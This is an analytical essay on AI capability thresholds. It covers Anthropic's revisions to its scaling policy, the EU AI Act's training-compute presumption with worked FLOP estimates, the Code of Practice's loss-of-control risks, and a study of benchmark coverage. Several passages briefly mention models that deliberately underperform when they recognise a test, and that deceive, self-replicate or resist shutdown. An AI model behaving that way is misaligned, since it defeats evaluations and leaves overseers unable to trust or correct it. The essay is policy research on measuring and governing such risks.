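Mowshowitz expects any leading developer to change a threshold, or find some way around it, if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless. He also expects developers to act if a model is obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold. He objects that an agreement made in advance is useful precisely when the developer is in a hurry and has reasons to explain a result away. Williams and Freund make a related point about the Risk Reports. Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, so it will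 "effectively be grading its own homework".

The policy's history gives some support to this charge. Eight days before it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. In February 2026 it reported that AI R&D-4 was getting hard to rule out, and two weeks later it abolished the threshold. If a model had reached that threshold under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to show that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals.

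Anthropic had a reason for each change. Its concern about biological threats was that large numbers of people would get past a model's safeguards, which they are more likely to do with a clever prompt than by stealing the weights. It was already publishing sabotage risk reports for every new model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, so abolishing AI R&D-4 removed less than it might seem. These reasons are plausible, but they would also suit a company under pressure to release a model, and outsiders can't tell which motive was stronger.

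Anthropic's best reply is that the fixed scores measured the wrong thing. If it had kept the 2023 rule, it would have had to adopt expensive safeguards once a model passed half of a list of placeholder tasks, even though it no longer thought the danger required them. It would also have had no threshold for AI research. Most of the tests it might have committed to in 2024 would be useless by now because current models would pass them.

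Newer proposals for fixed limits have similar problems. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training, and not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea on Anthropic's behalf and calls loss an excellent research tool, but thinks basing a limit on it has drawbacks. Pretraining loss does not depend on the later stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so a company could stay within the limit while its models became much better at research.

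The reply justifies changing a test, but does much less to justify changing the question the test is meant to answer. When scientists stopped using mercury below its freezing point, they still wanted to know how cold it was. Anthropic similarly kept its question when it replaced its placeholder tasks in 2024. But in February 2026 it stopped asking whether a model could do a junior researcher's job and began asking only about larger changes. Saturated tests were a reason to look for better evidence about the old question, and perhaps to admit that the answer was probably yes.

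However, Anthropic declared in November that it had met its AI research threshold, although it could have pointed to its uncertainty about current models and waited. This counts against the idea that it will always change a threshold when a result is unwelcome, and it fits the company's argument that the old policy discouraged frankness. Under the new policy, a declaration has much milder consequences for Anthropic because it no longer implies a pause, which may be part of why the company is more willing to admit that it has crossed a threshold. A company selling shares also has legal reasons to disclose its risks.

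A developer could keep using its own judgement but give up some control over the threshold. It could commit to outside review at a fixed score, whatever it thinks the score means, and apply any threshold change only to models it has not yet tested. Anthropic's policy partly does this by requiring outside review when a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the AI research threshold and the public version omits important information. But Anthropic decides whether both conditions hold, and its November decision named no model. METR has reviewed two of the reports anyway, and both times it disagreed with Anthropic about what the evidence showed. It found the 1.97 figure because Anthropic had given it the private version.

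## The EU AI Act: a legal definition by computing power

The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold for the most advanced models by law instead of leaving the choice to developers. The threshold is based on the amount of computing used to train a model, which a company can calculate without testing the model.

The Act, which entered into force in August 2024, puts extra duties on companies that bring "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" to market under their own names. These providers must evaluate the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

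### The definition and the presumption

The duties apply to general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities". *Article 3*, on the European Commission's website, defines these as capabilities that equal or surpass those "recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". Taken literally, this covers only models that at least match the best. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) applies the definition to models that are among the most advanced, and the required level rises as models improve. GPT-5 was among the most advanced in August 2025, with 150 points on Epoch AI's index, but by November 2026 the record was 174. A new model no better than GPT-5 would have met the definition in 2025 but probably would not now.

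The definition doesn't mention harm. The Act links it to harm by defining systemic risk as a risk that is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models and could affect the whole EU market through their reach or through damage to health, safety, rights or society. This relies on the auxiliary premise that only the most advanced models pose such risks. A weaker general-purpose model with a lot of extra training in virology might be an exception.

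*Article 51*, in the version in force since 27 July 2026, calls for "appropriate technical tools and methodologies", including benchmarks, to evaluate these capabilities, but it does not name specific ones. Under the same article, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, unless someone shows otherwise, if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of computer arithmetic, such as multiplying two decimal numbers).

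The European Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. It must consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the computing power used, and whether the model handles images as well as text. The Commission says in its answers to common questions that a model's autonomy or use of tools can also be decisive.

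### Estimating training compute

Providers may use any method of estimation they judge accurate to within 30 percent. For some large language models, the Commission suggests

C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where C is the training compute, P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (the units of text that a model processes) in the training. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters, which makes six.

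Take two invented models with 100 billion parameters each. One trains on 16 trillion tokens and the other on 18 trillion:

6 × (100 × 10⁹) × (16 × 10¹²) = 9.6 × 10²⁴

6 × (100 × 10⁹) × (18 × 10¹²) = 1.08 × 10²⁵

Only the second model is over the threshold. Under Article 52, its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model has crossed or will cross it. The two models probably differ very little in ability, and the permitted error in the computing estimates is larger than the gap between them. If each estimate is off by 30 percent, the first model's true figure could be as high as 1.25 × 10²⁵ and the second's as low as 7.6 × 10²⁴.

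The first provider must also count any training it does after release, because the Commission treats further training by the same company as part of the same model's lifecycle. Another 5 × 10²³ operations would bring the model's total to 1.01 × 10²⁵.

Providers can instead estimate the number of operations from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the running time, the chips' top speed, and the share of that speed they reach. One chip in the Commission's examples has a top speed of 989 trillion operations per second. At half that speed, which the Commission assumes, 10,000 of these chips would perform 10²⁵ operations in about 23 days.

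### What the estimate leaves out

Training compute is a cause of a model's capabilities, whereas a test score is supposed to be an effect of them. Judging capability by compute is like judging how hot a furnace is by the coal it burned. More coal usually means more heat, but a better furnace needs less coal. By Borsboom's definition of validity, compute would therefore not be a valid measure of capability. It can still be useful evidence, as fuel was when Daniell argued against Wedgwood's temperatures.

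Developers have been making training more efficient, so matching an existing model takes less computation. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's example of how AI progresses, then after three years, matching a model that once took 10²⁵ operations to train would take a twenty-seventh as many, or about 3.7 × 10²³.

The estimate also leaves out the computing a model uses when it answers. A model with 100 billion parameters needs roughly 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token, so a 1,000-token answer takes about 2 × 10¹⁴ and a million tokens of reasoning take about 2 × 10¹⁷. In simulated cyberattacks, each doubling of the computing available to a model while it worked raised its performance by roughly the same amount, though its training compute did not change.

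Some of the computing that shapes a model during development doesn't count either. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one, and the Commission lets the developer leave out the computing that trained the larger one. A small model with 20 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, would total about 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a fifth of the limit, even if the larger model took 10²⁶. By contrast, if a developer privately generates 100 samples of training text and keeps the best 10, the computing for all 100 counts.

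### Correcting the measure

The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with other models and uses training compute above 10²⁵ only as a reason to presume that a model meets the definition. A recital (an introductory paragraph explaining a law's purpose), which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, says that thresholds should be "strong predictors" of capability, and a predictor can be wrong about a particular model. If the Act had instead used a strict operational definition, in which high-impact capabilities meant training compute above 10²⁵, none of the omissions described above could lead to a wrong classification, and a provider could not object that its model was weak.

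A provider can contest the presumption when it notifies the Commission. It might argue that its model is well short of the most advanced ones, and support this with benchmark results, or with forecasts if training is unfinished. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. Safeguards do not exempt a model, because the Commission regards them as a way to manage a risk the model still poses. If the challenge succeeds, the provider must still notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially.

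Designation can correct the opposite error, where a model is highly capable despite its low training compute, as a distilled model can be. The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. The Commission must also change the 10²⁵ figure or add benchmarks when necessary to keep up with the technology. It does this through a delegated act, which changes details of a law without the full legislative process.

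The Commission takes a similar approach to deciding which models are general-purpose. It normally counts a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ operations to train and can generate language, or turn text into images or video. But a model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, even if it took 10²⁴ operations to train.

In practice, 10²⁵ operations is closer to a definition than the Act's wording suggests. According to the guidelines, only compute thresholds oblige a provider to notify the Commission, until a delegated act changes the rules. A company that trained a highly capable model with 9 × 10²⁴ operations would not have to report it, so the Commission would have to find the model and designate it. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that the Commission made reviewing the compute threshold a priority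 for the year but gave lower priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk.

### The case for a fixed number

The best argument for using compute is that a company can know its duties before its model exists. The law firm Pinsent Masons points out that providers should know in advance that they will exceed the threshold, because training takes so much planning. The Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before the main training run begins. Capability tests cannot be run this early because there is no finished model to test.

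A fixed compute threshold also treats companies more equally. If two companies train models with the same compute, both models fall on the same side of the threshold, even if one company has much better testers. Careless elicitation can't lower the total, and neither can a model that recognizes a test and deliberately does badly. Applying the threshold also takes little work. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026, far too few to test every new model to find out which ones need a closer look.

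The threshold can therefore work as an agreed trigger. A provider whose model crosses it has to investigate the model and manage the risks, but can still release it, so mistakes are less serious than they would be if crossing the threshold meant a ban.

The drawbacks of the threshold grow as it ages. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, describes it as a relic of 2023 that tens of models were expected to pass within months. According to LexisNexis, Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, already exceeds it. That model scores 44 points below the record on Epoch's own index, so a new model like it would fit the Act's definition poorly. If many providers contest the presumption for such models, a small staff will have to assess their arguments, and the threshold will save much less work.

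Raising the threshold would exclude more of these weaker models, but also more of the strong ones that developers had trained efficiently. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own firms, and that experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. But frequent changes would give companies less of the certainty that justifies a fixed number. Legislators amended the Act in July 2026, mainly to delay other duties (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), but the threshold is still 10²⁵.

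### The Code of Practice

Compute determines which providers must assess systemic risks, but not how they do so. The EU's Code of Practice sets out measures they may follow to meet their duties. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) describes a continuous process in which providers identify risks, assess how likely and how severe they are, reduce them, monitor the model after release, and report serious incidents. The Code covers four main risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

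The Code describes these risks in words rather than defining any of them by a test score. It describes loss of control as humans losing "the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" (quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, 2025). It lists possible sources of this risk, including self-replication, deception and resistance to changes in a model's goals. Providers have to consider what a model can do, what it tends to do, and how the setting in which people use it could make harm easier.

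This resembles Cronbach and Meehl's network more than an operational definition, but it lacks the laws that connect the network's parts. The Code doesn't specify which combinations of capabilities and tendencies produce which risk, so Prandi and colleagues had to work out the connections. Evaluation methods are also unsettled, and the Commission expects that outside evaluators may use inconsistent ones at first. It plans to allow for this when it enforces the rules.

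### Counting benchmark questions

Prandi and colleagues wanted to know whether the benchmarks that companies commonly report could provide the evidence the Code requires. They chose five from the public documents of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google, and added a newer one, Humanity's Last Exam. Together the six contain 194,955 questions, more than half of them from MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects.

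Experts labelled a sample of 597 questions by the capabilities and tendencies each one tests. The researchers then used Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model whose labels best matched the experts', to label the whole collection. A question could have several labels. The table gives some of the totals.

| What the question tests | Questions |
|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate | 104,640 |
| Misalignment with human intent | 813 |
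| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 |
| Knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats | 17 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 |
| Automated AI research | 0 |

Only 844 questions, or 0.4 percent, had any connection with loss of control, and even this figure overstates the coverage. Nearly all of them were the questions about misalignment, which mostly test knowledge of ethical theories from philosophy exams. Answering a question about Kant's ethics correctly does not show whether a model would resist being shut down.

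Caban (2026) repeats the finding in a broader form in *Measurement Without Validity*, writing that these loss-of-control capabilities receive no coverage in "the entire public benchmark corpus". Prandi and colleagues studied only six benchmarks. They left out tests of coding and mathematics, and they acknowledged that companies also use more specialized evaluations. Their survey lists SecureBio tests among those that OpenAI and Anthropic use, but the six benchmarks don't include them. The broader claim was already false when their study appeared in August 2025, because AISI had published RepliBench by then.

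Caban provides no new count. Repeating the original count would probably give a similar result, since the six benchmarks are largely fixed, but other tests now cover more of the gaps. ExploitGym covers hacking, METR tests models on AI research, and Palisade has tested self-replication. The number of questions is also a poor measure of coverage. A thousand multiple-choice questions about self-replication would be weaker evidence that a model can copy itself than a single trial in which it does so. The study's narrower conclusion still holds, because a provider that reported only those six benchmarks would have almost no evidence about loss of control.
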